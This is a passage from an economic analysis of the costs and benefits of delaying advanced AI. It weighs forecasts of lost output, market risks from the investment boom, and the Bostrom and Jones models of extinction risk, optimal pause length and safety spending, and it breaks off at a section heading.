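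The forecasts with the smallest gains should also be reduced the most to exclude benefits that today's models can already provide. Arnon's paper allows a rough estimate of the share to exclude. He assumes that the saving in labour costs rises from 25% with current tools to 40% over the coming decades, and in his formula the gain is proportional to the saving. If the saving stayed at 25%, about five-eighths of the eventual gain would still arrive. On this estimate, getting better tools two years late would cost only three-eighths of the $1.1 trillion, or about $0.4 trillion. The true cost could be lower, since better software around existing models might also raise the saving. It could be higher, because Arnon also expects firms to automate more kinds of tasks over time, and some of those may need better models.

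### The closest published estimate

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for RAND, comes closest to directly estimating the cost of a delay. It compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can copy themselves and replace workers and researchers. Across 1,000 simulations up to 2045, growth averages 2.0% a year with assistive AI alone and 5.8% with agents.

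He then asks how much it would be worth for agents to be able to start copying themselves a year earlier. The median answer is 0.7 times annual GDP at a 5% discount rate, 0.6 at 8% and 0.4 at 12%. At 8%, a month is worth about 5% of GDP, or $1.4 trillion. If a delay costs as much as an equal acceleration gains, a one-year delay would cost a $30 trillion economy about $21 trillion at a 5% discount rate. That is more than the cost in the extreme scenario and slightly less than the low end of Amodei's range.

 

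Part of the $1.4 trillion comes from growth that would happen without AI, because Sytsma's formula moves the whole economy forward by a year. The same formula gives roughly 0.2 times GDP for an economy that grows at 1.8% a year with no AI. That is about a third of his median and nearly all of his low-end result (0.2 to 0.3 times GDP).

The monthly figure also can't be extrapolated to long delays. At 0.6 times GDP a year, a ten-year delay would cost six times GDP, but Sytsma's own estimate of the cost of going without agents altogether until 2045 is 1.2 to 2.8 times GDP, depending on how risk-averse the decision-maker is.

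The high results are also sensitive to assumptions, most of all to how many AI workers a given amount of compute can support. Sytsma has no direct evidence for that number and varies it a thousandfold. Because he also assumes that developers have solved alignment and that workers move smoothly into new jobs, he presents the gains as an upper bound. He warns that rushing could undermine the safety work that the gains depend on.

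### Two guesses from the forums

One forum poster guessed that the world could easily lose $3 trillion of economic value over the next few years if AI progress seriously stopped. In the table, that figure falls between the two-year costs for the median survey answer and the substantial scenario.

If the gains built up in a straight line over four years, AI would add a total of about $1 trillion, $5 trillion or $19 trillion before 2030 in the three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues. The real totals would be smaller, since most of the gains in those scenarios come after 2027. A loss of $3 trillion is therefore reasonable for someone who expects substantial change and thinks that well over half of it needs new models. Someone who expects modest change can rule it out, because AI would add less than that in total.

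The other guess is that a ten-year delay would cost AI companies $5 trillion in expected value. It comes from *Should you increase AI alignment funding*, the LessWrong post with the rough calculation of how far money can replace time. This isn't an estimate of lost output, but the figure is close to the ten-year cost under Arnon's forecast and about half the cost under the median survey answer.

The $5 trillion estimate assumes weak AI, so it is an odd choice for people who worry about superintelligence, since the danger they describe comes from very strong AI. For anyone who expects AI far beyond human ability within the decade, the relevant estimates are at the bottom of the table, where a ten-year delay costs $69 trillion or more if the AI turns out to be safe.

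### What happens if the investment boom stops

A real slowdown would hit the economy in the middle of an investment boom, whereas the delay formula treats the economy as moving smoothly from one path to another. According to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, Bloomberg Economics estimates that AI-related investment accounted for half of the roughly 2% US growth over the past year.

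Half of 2% is one percentage point, or about $300 billion. Only an increase in investment adds to growth, so this contribution would disappear if companies kept building at today's pace. If they cut back, investment would subtract from growth. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, and cutting that by a third would remove about $240 billion, or 0.8% of GDP. Some of that loss would fall on other countries, because US companies import many of their chips.

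Even more money is at stake in the stock market. NDTV reports that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has gained nearly $33 trillion in value since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most of it from companies whose prospects depend on AI. Nearly three-quarters of the index's rise came from 20 companies. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in August that the Nasdaq 100 could fall by as much as 50% if returns on AI spending disappoint. He was not estimating the effect of a slowdown in AI development.

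Debt adds to the danger. The four big spenders used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but as their spare cash runs out they increasingly have to borrow or sell shares, at a time when the interest rate on ten-year US government debt has passed 5%. NDTV puts their commitments for expenses such as leases and energy at almost $2.4 trillion, most of it related to AI. Companies would still owe much of this money if a slowdown reduced their need for the buildings.

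Only some of these losses are lost output. The economy produces less when construction workers are out of work, data centres are left unfinished and chips sit idle. A fall in share prices is only a change in asset prices, and V already includes much of the lost profit behind it. A default by a data-centre company is a transfer, unless its lenders then cut credit to other borrowers.

Falling asset prices can still cause real losses, because people who feel poorer spend less. If a crash wiped out $10 trillion of household wealth and people cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost (both numbers are illustrative), spending would fall by $300 billion a year, or 1% of GDP. The Korea Times article predicts that the bubble will burst sooner or later, damaging retirement savings and consumer confidence and possibly causing a recession.

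In a comment on *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, a reader argues that money leaving AI would move to its next-best use, with shares adjusting quickly and workers and equipment taking longer. If so, any lasting loss would come mainly from lower productivity, which the delay formula measures. The post predicts that robotics would keep advancing through a two-year pause, partly because robot makers would no longer compete with AI training for the same resources.

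The transition could nevertheless cost more than the delay. A recession that left US output 2% lower for two years would cost $1.2 trillion, slightly more than a two-year delay under Arnon's forecast. But if AI adds as little as Arnon expects, investors in the boom will be disappointed anyway. A slowdown would then bring the crash forward and perhaps make it worse, and only the extra damage would count as a cost of the slowdown. If AI adds a great deal, the boom is justified and a slowdown would interrupt it, but the postponed output would be so large that even a bad recession would be a small part of the total cost.

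A slowdown also need not stop companies from building data centres. If a rule limited training but let companies use their chips to serve customers, demand from those customers could justify many of the same data centres. Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist at the financial company Ameriprise quoted by NDTV, thinks slower AI development would probably mean less capital expenditure. That seems likely under a full halt but is less clear under a rule that limits only training.

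### Whether today's models could carry growth through a pause

Some people think pausing frontier development would cost the economy little for years. A columnist in Semafor argues that if it stopped today, current capabilities would be enough for years of innovation and growth, given more data centres. The column is about the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a deal between the US and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

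The claim about today's models is the columnist's own, and Plan A is poor evidence for it. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* notes that companies could keep using existing systems in products during the restrictions. But they would also get better ones. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review by the investor who wrote the post on financial costs, says that AI in the scenario keeps improving until about 2035, when it matches top human experts at almost everything. US growth passes 80% a year in 2033, which the reviewer finds high, guessing 30% to 60% instead. The growth comes from AI much better than today's and huge numbers of robots.

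The scenario also has a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would slow AI progress to a tenth of its former speed or less. The economy would then be much closer to running on existing models, and the reviewer says growth would be much slower.

A slowdown can have an immense opportunity cost even if the economy grows fast during it. The cost is the difference between the economy's path with the slowdown and its path without it. In the world of Plan A, for example, superintelligence would have arrived ten years earlier without the deal.

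The columnist's claim has better support in how slowly firms turn AI into output. Arnon estimates that generative AI added only 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025. About 26% of workers used it at work in the second half of 2024, which is fast by historical standards, but past technologies such as the personal computer took about ten years to reach 40% to 50% of workers. Where people do use AI tools, the gains are considerable. The tools saved around 25% on average in the studies he collects, and several of those studies tested tools that are now more than three years old.

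In a 2026 column in Mint, a former governor of India's central bank says he thinks mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that few of them can make full use of the most advanced models. He writes that AI can now settle open questions in mathematics, but his own bank still has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a funds transfer.

The model from Korinek and colleagues shows how much adoption alone might increase AI's effect on the economy. In the modest scenario, AI can handle 20% of tasks by 2030 and people use it for a fifth of those, or 4% of all tasks. If capabilities stayed at that level but people used AI for three-fifths of the tasks it can handle, as in the extreme scenario, it would affect 12% of all tasks, the same share as in the substantial scenario. The total gain would be smaller than in the substantial scenario, because that scenario also assumes that AI helps more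 with each task.

Slow adoption makes a pause cheap only if adoption is slow because of the firms themselves, not because of the models. Suppose a hospital needs five years to reorganise its records before any AI can help much. A better model that arrives two years late costs the hospital nothing, as long as it arrives before the reorganisation is finished. But if the hospital is waiting for a model that makes fewer mistakes, and will need five years to adopt it once it exists, a two-year delay in the model delays the benefits by two years. Each case surely applies to some firms, and we can't distinguish the two using figures on how many people use AI.

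The cost also depends on the kind of slowdown. A limit on training could free chips for customers, which is necessary for the argument about existing models to hold. A pause on building data centres would leave fewer chips for them. The Mint column favours slower construction partly because it would make AI more expensive to use and give firms less reason to replace their staff. That may be a good reason, but slower construction would give up some of the gains that are supposed to keep the cost of a frontier pause low.

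The strongest reply to the claim comes from the forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, which argues that as AI accounts for more of economic growth, pausing it will come to mean halting most growth. It compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. The comparison holds only if AI becomes able to replace human labour in general, which the lower forecasts in the table do not predict.

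If it does, a year's pause costs far more the later it comes. Arnon expects AI to add 0.09 percentage points to productivity growth in 2027, which is about $27 billion of output in a $30 trillion economy. In the extreme scenario, AI accounts for about 13 of the 15 percentage points of growth in 2030, so losing that contribution for a year would lower output by about $5 trillion. Some of that growth would continue during a pause, because firms would still be adopting existing models. But the AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when a year's pause would cost the most in this scenario.

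## When is a delay worth the lives it costs?

Roughly 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would speed up medicine, some of the people who die during a slowdown would otherwise have lived, and GDP figures don't include those deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would prevent one death in ten. A year's delay would then result in about 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Even at $2 million a life, a fifth of the usual US figure, those lives would be valued at $12 trillion. By comparison, a worldwide one-year delay would cost at most about $9 trillion in output in the substantial scenario from Korinek and colleagues.

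The true number of deaths could be much lower. New treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, which takes years no matter how good the AI that designed them is. As with lost output, only the deaths that better models would have prevented count against a slowdown.

A slowdown is also meant to save lives, so we can compare the years of life it might save with the years it might lose, without putting a price on either.

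### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) examines in detail when a delay is worth the lives lost during it. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, which here means that he counts only what happens to people who are alive now. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal, where a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die first.

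His first model allows two choices, to launch at once or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left (a world life expectancy of 73, less a median age of a little over 30, rounded). With it, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

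(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

The second model lets the risk fall while the world waits, because safety research continues. Slightly rearranged, Bostrom's condition for waiting a little longer is:

r × p > m0 × (1 − p) − m1

p is the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m0 before the launch (2.5%, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years) and m1 after a successful one (0.07%). The left side is how much another year of safety work would reduce the risk. The right side is mostly the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. The small m1 term credits the delay with the ordinary life people live during that year.

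If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, waiting is worthwhile at first. Another year of delay removes about 2.6 percentage points of risk, while the deaths during that year do as much harm as adding 1.2 points. As the risk falls, each year of safety work removes less of it, and the people who die in the meantime miss a better chance of a good outcome. The benefit and harm of waiting another year become equal after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32% and a fifth of the people alive at the start have died.

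In this model, this plan is the best one for people alive today. It gives them a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 years for an immediate launch and about 507 years for a launch after 40 years, even though the risk would by then be only 6%. The plan still has a nearly one-in-three chance of killing everyone still alive at launch.

Bostrom's formula gives these results for other rates of safety progress, again from a starting risk of 50%:

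| Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and it doesn't need to last long if progress is very fast. The model doesn't include funding, but the table suggests how funding might affect the best wait and the risk at launch. If more alignment research raised the yearly fall in risk from 5% to 10%, the best wait would hardly change, but the risk at launch would drop from 32% to 19%. If it raised the yearly fall from 1% to 5%, the best wait would increase from zero to almost nine years.

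Discounting makes the best delay longer. At 3% a year, centuries of extra life are worth much less today, while a failed launch would still take away the years people have just ahead of them. In the 5% case, the best delay rises from 8.8 to about 15 years. The effect reverses if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner. If life were twice as good, the best delay would be 8.5 years without discounting and under six years with it.

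Age groups also have conflicting interests, which an average hides. In the same case without discounting, someone with ten years left does best if the launch is immediate, at a 50% risk, while someone with 60 years left does best if it is delayed by nearly 15 years.

Safety work is unlikely to progress at a steady rate, so in a later model Bostrom divides the wait into the time until superintelligence is technically ready and a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it. He expects moderate progress in the first part. Once the system exists, he expects very fast progress for some weeks or months, because researchers can test it and use it to help them. He then expects fast progress for about a year, ordinary progress for several more years, and very slow progress after that.

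With these assumptions, the best pause is often between a few months and a few years. If the decision-maker also controls the first part, shortening it is often best. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, developers run safety tests during the pause. The best plan then has no fixed launch date, and developers launch if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

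The advice to hurry beforehand relies heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed because nobody has had such a system to study. It also relies on researchers being able to study the system safely before they know whether it is aligned. And a developer can pause only as long as its lead allows, which Bostrom thinks is currently a few months.

He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For instance, it might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters, or hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI jumps ahead when it ends. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

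### Objections to the calculation

Assuming a million years instead of 1,400 shortens the best wait in the 5% case only from 8.8 to 8.2 years, because at 1,400 years people already lose almost everything if they die before a successful launch. Some readers objected that the choice of 1,400 years settles the answer in advance. One thought the paper could as easily have assumed a million years and that an immediate launch would then have looked best in all but extreme cases, but the formula doesn't support that.

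A much smaller gain does change the result. If people lived for 60 more years after a launch instead of 1,400, the best wait would be about 30 years and the risk at launch would be 11%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence would end ageing, but very little on how many centuries people would live afterwards.

Bostrom also agrees that a longer wait would be justified if researchers could treat ageing without superintelligence. He models a case in which the death rate drops to the same low level before the launch, and at a 3% discount rate the best pauses become longer, but not dramatically. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He answered that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to reduce the deaths that occur during the wait, but has been slow so far.

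Another criticism starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the share of humanity that dies, as well as the chance that everyone does. A deal that kills 97% of people today and gives the other 3% a life of 1,400 years would then score the same as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the deal horrifying, and the critic thought the launch was even worse, because the deal's survivors could at least have descendants.

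He replied that the first model shows when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and pointed out that the deal would leave people with extremely unequal lives. The critic answered that the later models have the same problem. In the 5% case, for example, the best plan scores the same as killing 32% of people to extend the lives of the rest. The replies give good reasons to reject the deal, but those reasons depend on rights and equality, and if these count, a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch either.

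People alive now care about more than their own lifespans. They may want their children to be happy and the world to carry on, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom thinks concern for children favours waiting and concern for parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. He accepts that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis.

Even a modest wish to help future generations makes a much longer delay acceptable. One reader tested the model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them. In the 5% case, people could then wait almost 22 years instead of about nine, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

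### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom refers to his earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which reached a very different answer by counting everyone who might ever live. A civilisation that spread through the surrounding galaxies could support an enormous population. Even by his cautious estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

The essay still concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a decade or a century loses only a tiny part of the total, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

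The two papers don't contradict each other, because they count different people's lives. The 2003 essay already noted that someone who cares only about existing people should put much more weight on speed, since those people have to live long enough to benefit.

The disagreement is about one term in the condition for waiting, the yearly harm from delay. For people alive now, this is their death rate of 2.5%. If the aim is for humanity to survive, ordinary deaths don't count, and the yearly harm is the chance that some other disaster ends humanity first. Suppose this chance is 0.1% a year, an invented figure. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait is then about 64 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch is 2% instead of 32%.

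Few people hold either view in its pure form. Bostrom defends the narrower one by saying that it is one part of a plausible morality and that voters and governments give little weight to people in the distant future. A critic replied that governments do plan for later generations, for instance by requiring nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Caring less about future people is also very different from not caring whether any exist.

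### How much risk would greater wealth justify?

Bostrom's results depend mostly on longer lives, while Charles Jones starts from the benefit of higher living standards. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In one simple model with illustrative numbers, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Using the AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the percentage gain in consumption is ten times the risk. In the US, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption of about $40,000. That ratio rises as people get richer, so the risk eventually stops being worthwhile.

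How long society should use the AI depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With that coefficient and an extinction risk of 1% a year, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, society shouldn't start at all at either coefficient.

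The results differ so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when the coefficient is above 1. On Jones's scale, at a coefficient of 2, an average American's yearly wellbeing is 6 and the maximum is 7. Infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that anyway.

A second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. In this model, life expectancy is 100 years without AI, and halving the death rate doubles it to 200.

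| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a coefficient of 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than infinite wealth does. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does, and it is the same kind of thing that extinction takes away. At Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes the total value of people's future lives about a third larger, which alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction.

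Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, the acceptable risk at a coefficient of 2 falls from 7% to 3%, as one would expect from *Astronomical Waste*. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

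The 91% comes from a choice between using AI now and never using it. If society could wait ten years, make the AI safer and then get the longer lives, nearly all of those later generations would still benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that his calculations apply from then on. He also points out that in his model, as in Bostrom's, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

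*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind those results, and in the corrected version a pause is best in some cases.

### When moving faster lowers the risk

Bostrom and Jones both treat AI mainly as a danger at the moment of launch. This is an example of step risk, which many economists call transition risk. Step risk comes from each advance to a higher level of capability, such as the first launch of an AI that might be misaligned. State risk instead builds up with the time spent at a given level. For example, every year in which nuclear weapons exist carries some chance of nuclear war.

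Whether speed is dangerous depends on which kind of risk dominates. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) shows that faster progress lowers the total risk if all of it is state risk. If humanity must pass through a level of technology that carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the total risk is 18% if this takes 20 years and just under 10% if it takes ten. Stopping at that level for good is the worst choice, because a constant risk, however small, eventually ends in catastrophe. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 50% chance of surviving 700 years.

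Growth can also make people safer by making them richer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a society becomes willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, as pollution does in some accounts of economic development, and faster growth would bring the safer period sooner.

Step risk, the danger that comes with each advance, weakens the argument for speed. If that danger is fixed, ten advances carry the same total step risk whether they take one year or ten. If hurrying makes each advance more dangerous, slowing down lowers the total, but the reduction might still be smaller than the state risk that builds up in the meantime.

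Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration makes survival less likely, because safety measures improve on a fixed timetable and faster technology outpaces them. Advocates of a slowdown have a similar fear. If alignment research needs a certain number of years, speeding up AI means less of that research is done by the time AI arrives. The result in favour of speed is strongest when policy responds optimally to danger, which is a demanding assumption for AI regulation in 2026.

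The newer version of the paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and could easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, takes this to mean that slowing technological progress usually makes catastrophe more likely. But that rate could be lower than the current one, and according to a passage that 2PM quotes, faster growth could increase transition risk.

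The argument also concerns technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. Slowing frontier AI would still let work on vaccines, for instance, continue, but without whatever help better models would have given it.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the best reason to bring superintelligence forward as the chance that an aligned one could guide humanity past other dangers, such as advances in synthetic biology that would let anyone cause a catastrophe. It also describes an alternative called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Superintelligence could then come later without leaving people exposed to the other dangers for longer. This is harder than slowing AI alone, because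 somebody would have to restrain synthetic biology as well.

### When a delay lowers the risk

A delay lowers the total risk if what researchers learn about safety during the wait removes more risk than the extra time adds. The total risk after a delay of D years is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − s)^D × (1 − p_D)

Here s is the yearly state risk and p_D is the step risk that remains after D years.

Suppose that launching a much more capable AI today carries a step risk of 20%, that safety research reduces this by a tenth each year, and that the state risk is 0.5% a year. All three numbers are invented. After two years the step risk is 16.2% and the total risk, including the state risk from those two years, is 17.0%, so the delay lowers the total by three percentage points. If the state risk were 3% a year, the total would be 21.2%, higher than the risk of launching today. The first year of delay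 breaks even at a state risk of about 2.4%. This threshold falls with each further year, because research is then removing a tenth of a smaller step risk.

These totals count only whether humanity survives, but some people alive today may die during the delay. With Bostrom's lifespan figures, the two-year delay that cuts the risk by three percentage points lowers the life expectancy of people alive today from 1,120 years to about 1,107. The delay can therefore improve humanity's chances of survival while leaving the people who must decide on it slightly worse off.

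The result also depends on what happens to research during the delay. If a badly designed pause broke up research teams or took away the models they need to study, the step risk might fall by only 2% a year. The total after two years would then still be 20%, the same as with no delay. If extra funding raised the yearly fall to 20%, the total would be 13.7%.

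## How much is a reduction in the risk worth?

US agencies have a standard way to put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains it with an example. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and together they would pay $10 million. That total is the value of a statistical life. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

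Economists infer the value of a statistical life mostly from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs or what households spend on smoke detectors. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen because the department adjusts it for prices and incomes. The $10 million used in most arguments about AI is therefore somewhat low.

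An executive order requires federal agencies to compare costs and benefits for any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more. If each prevented death is valued at $10 million, a rule that costs $500 million and prevents 100 deaths passes, because its benefit is $1 billion.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the lives that its clean-air rules save, because it considered its earlier estimates too uncertain (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop this way of valuing lives more than forty years ago, said in comments published by Carrier Management (2026) that giving it up would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulation. Estimates of the risk from AI are far less certain than estimates of the harm from soot, so a government that applied the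 EPA's new standard consistently would put no money value on reducing that risk either.

### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply the method to AI. Jones starts with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. Jones admits that the analogy is limited, partly because nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The 4% was also lost output, so it is a closer precedent for a slowdown than for a research budget.

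Jones also starts from the premise that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, that is 5% to 10% of income a year. But people would pay this much only if the money removed the entire risk, so Jones needs a model of how much the spending reduces it.

In the model, a person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The person chooses x to maximise:

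u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the wellbeing from consumption before the danger arrives, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of life afterwards and β discounts the future. V includes nobody who is not yet born. The best x satisfies:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Jones rearranges this into a rule for s, the share of income to spend:

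s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, v is about 180. With η at 0.01 and the risk at 1%, the rule gives 1.8% of GDP.

Nobody has measured how the risk responds to spending, so Jones assumes a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

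δ₀ is the risk with no spending, 1% in the baseline. φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, which he sets at half. α controls how quickly the money works, and he sets it through a more intuitive parameter, ξ, the share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate. This is also half in the baseline. A year's GDP therefore lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones spells out in slides from August 2025.

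The table shows what the model recommends each year for ten years, and how the answer changes when one assumption does.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
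| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the bill, because there is soon little removable risk left.

Jones then runs the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. If the starting risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending falls to 12.8%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that he couldn't give the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

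### When the best spending is zero

The model recommends no spending when even the first dollar removes too little risk. Jones's approximate condition for this is:

ξ × T × W < 1

T is the number of years until the danger arrives. W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, which is 0.6 of a year's GDP in the baseline. The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money is a fifth as effective, or can remove a fifth as much of the risk, the left side drops to 0.6 and the best budget is zero. The best budget is also zero at a starting risk of 0.1%.

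However, the baseline fails a simpler comparison of cost and benefit. Spending a year's entire GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers each person's risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. Jones treats income over the whole ten-year period as one unit, so a year's GDP is a tenth of a unit. But he sets the value of a life at 180 units, when $10 million represents 180 years of consumption, not 180 ten-year periods. This makes a life worth ten times too much compared with the money spent to protect it. The paper's introduction spreads people's willingness to pay over 10 to 20 years, but the model doesn't.

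With matching units, T drops out and the condition is roughly ξ × W < 1. The baseline value of ξ × W is 0.3, so the best budget is zero, and most of the simulations would probably give zero as well. At a higher risk of 5%, the median answer to some of the survey questions Jones cites, the corrected model would recommend spending about 8% of GDP a year. In the abstract of the chapter he later published, Jones kept the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified.

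The correction is a weak argument against a larger safety budget, because ξ is an assumption too. In the baseline, even the first dollars remove risk at a cost of about $87 trillion per percentage point. People who want $10 billion for alignment research expect it to be far more effective than that, and they could be right about the first $10 billion even if spending a whole year's GDP would be absurd. But the return could also be worse than Jones allows. In the comments on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold), one reader asked how much risk reduction a dollar was supposed to buy, and noted that many people who work on reducing the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Jones's model leaves out the possibility that more spending increases the risk.

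### Large risks and limited incomes

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks. The EPA says its rules typically lower people's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. Scaling the figure up to large enough risks gives absurd results. At $10 million each, 340 million Americans would pay $3,400 trillion to avoid certain death, which is more than 100 times US GDP.

Jones's model avoids this because the money comes out of consumption, and the more people give up, the more they value what remains. In the baseline, once they give up 15.8% of their income, another dollar matters about 40% more to them than the first one did. A rough version of his formula ignores this effect, which is one reason it gives an optimal spending level of 40% of GDP, compared with 15.8% in the full model. Most of the gap arises because the rough version also ignores that safety spending works less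 well as it grows. Correcting that alone lowers the answer to about 21%. The unit problem affects all three figures, but the mechanism still works.

The scale of wellbeing from his 2024 paper shows how much income limits what people would pay. On that scale, with a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Someone would accept a permanent cut in consumption of 6p ÷ (1 + 6p) to avoid a one-time risk of death p:

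| Risk avoided | Cut in consumption by simple multiplication | Cut people would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |

Simple multiplication is therefore accurate enough for a change of about one percentage point, but it overstates the value of a ten-point change by more than half.

### Objections from other economists

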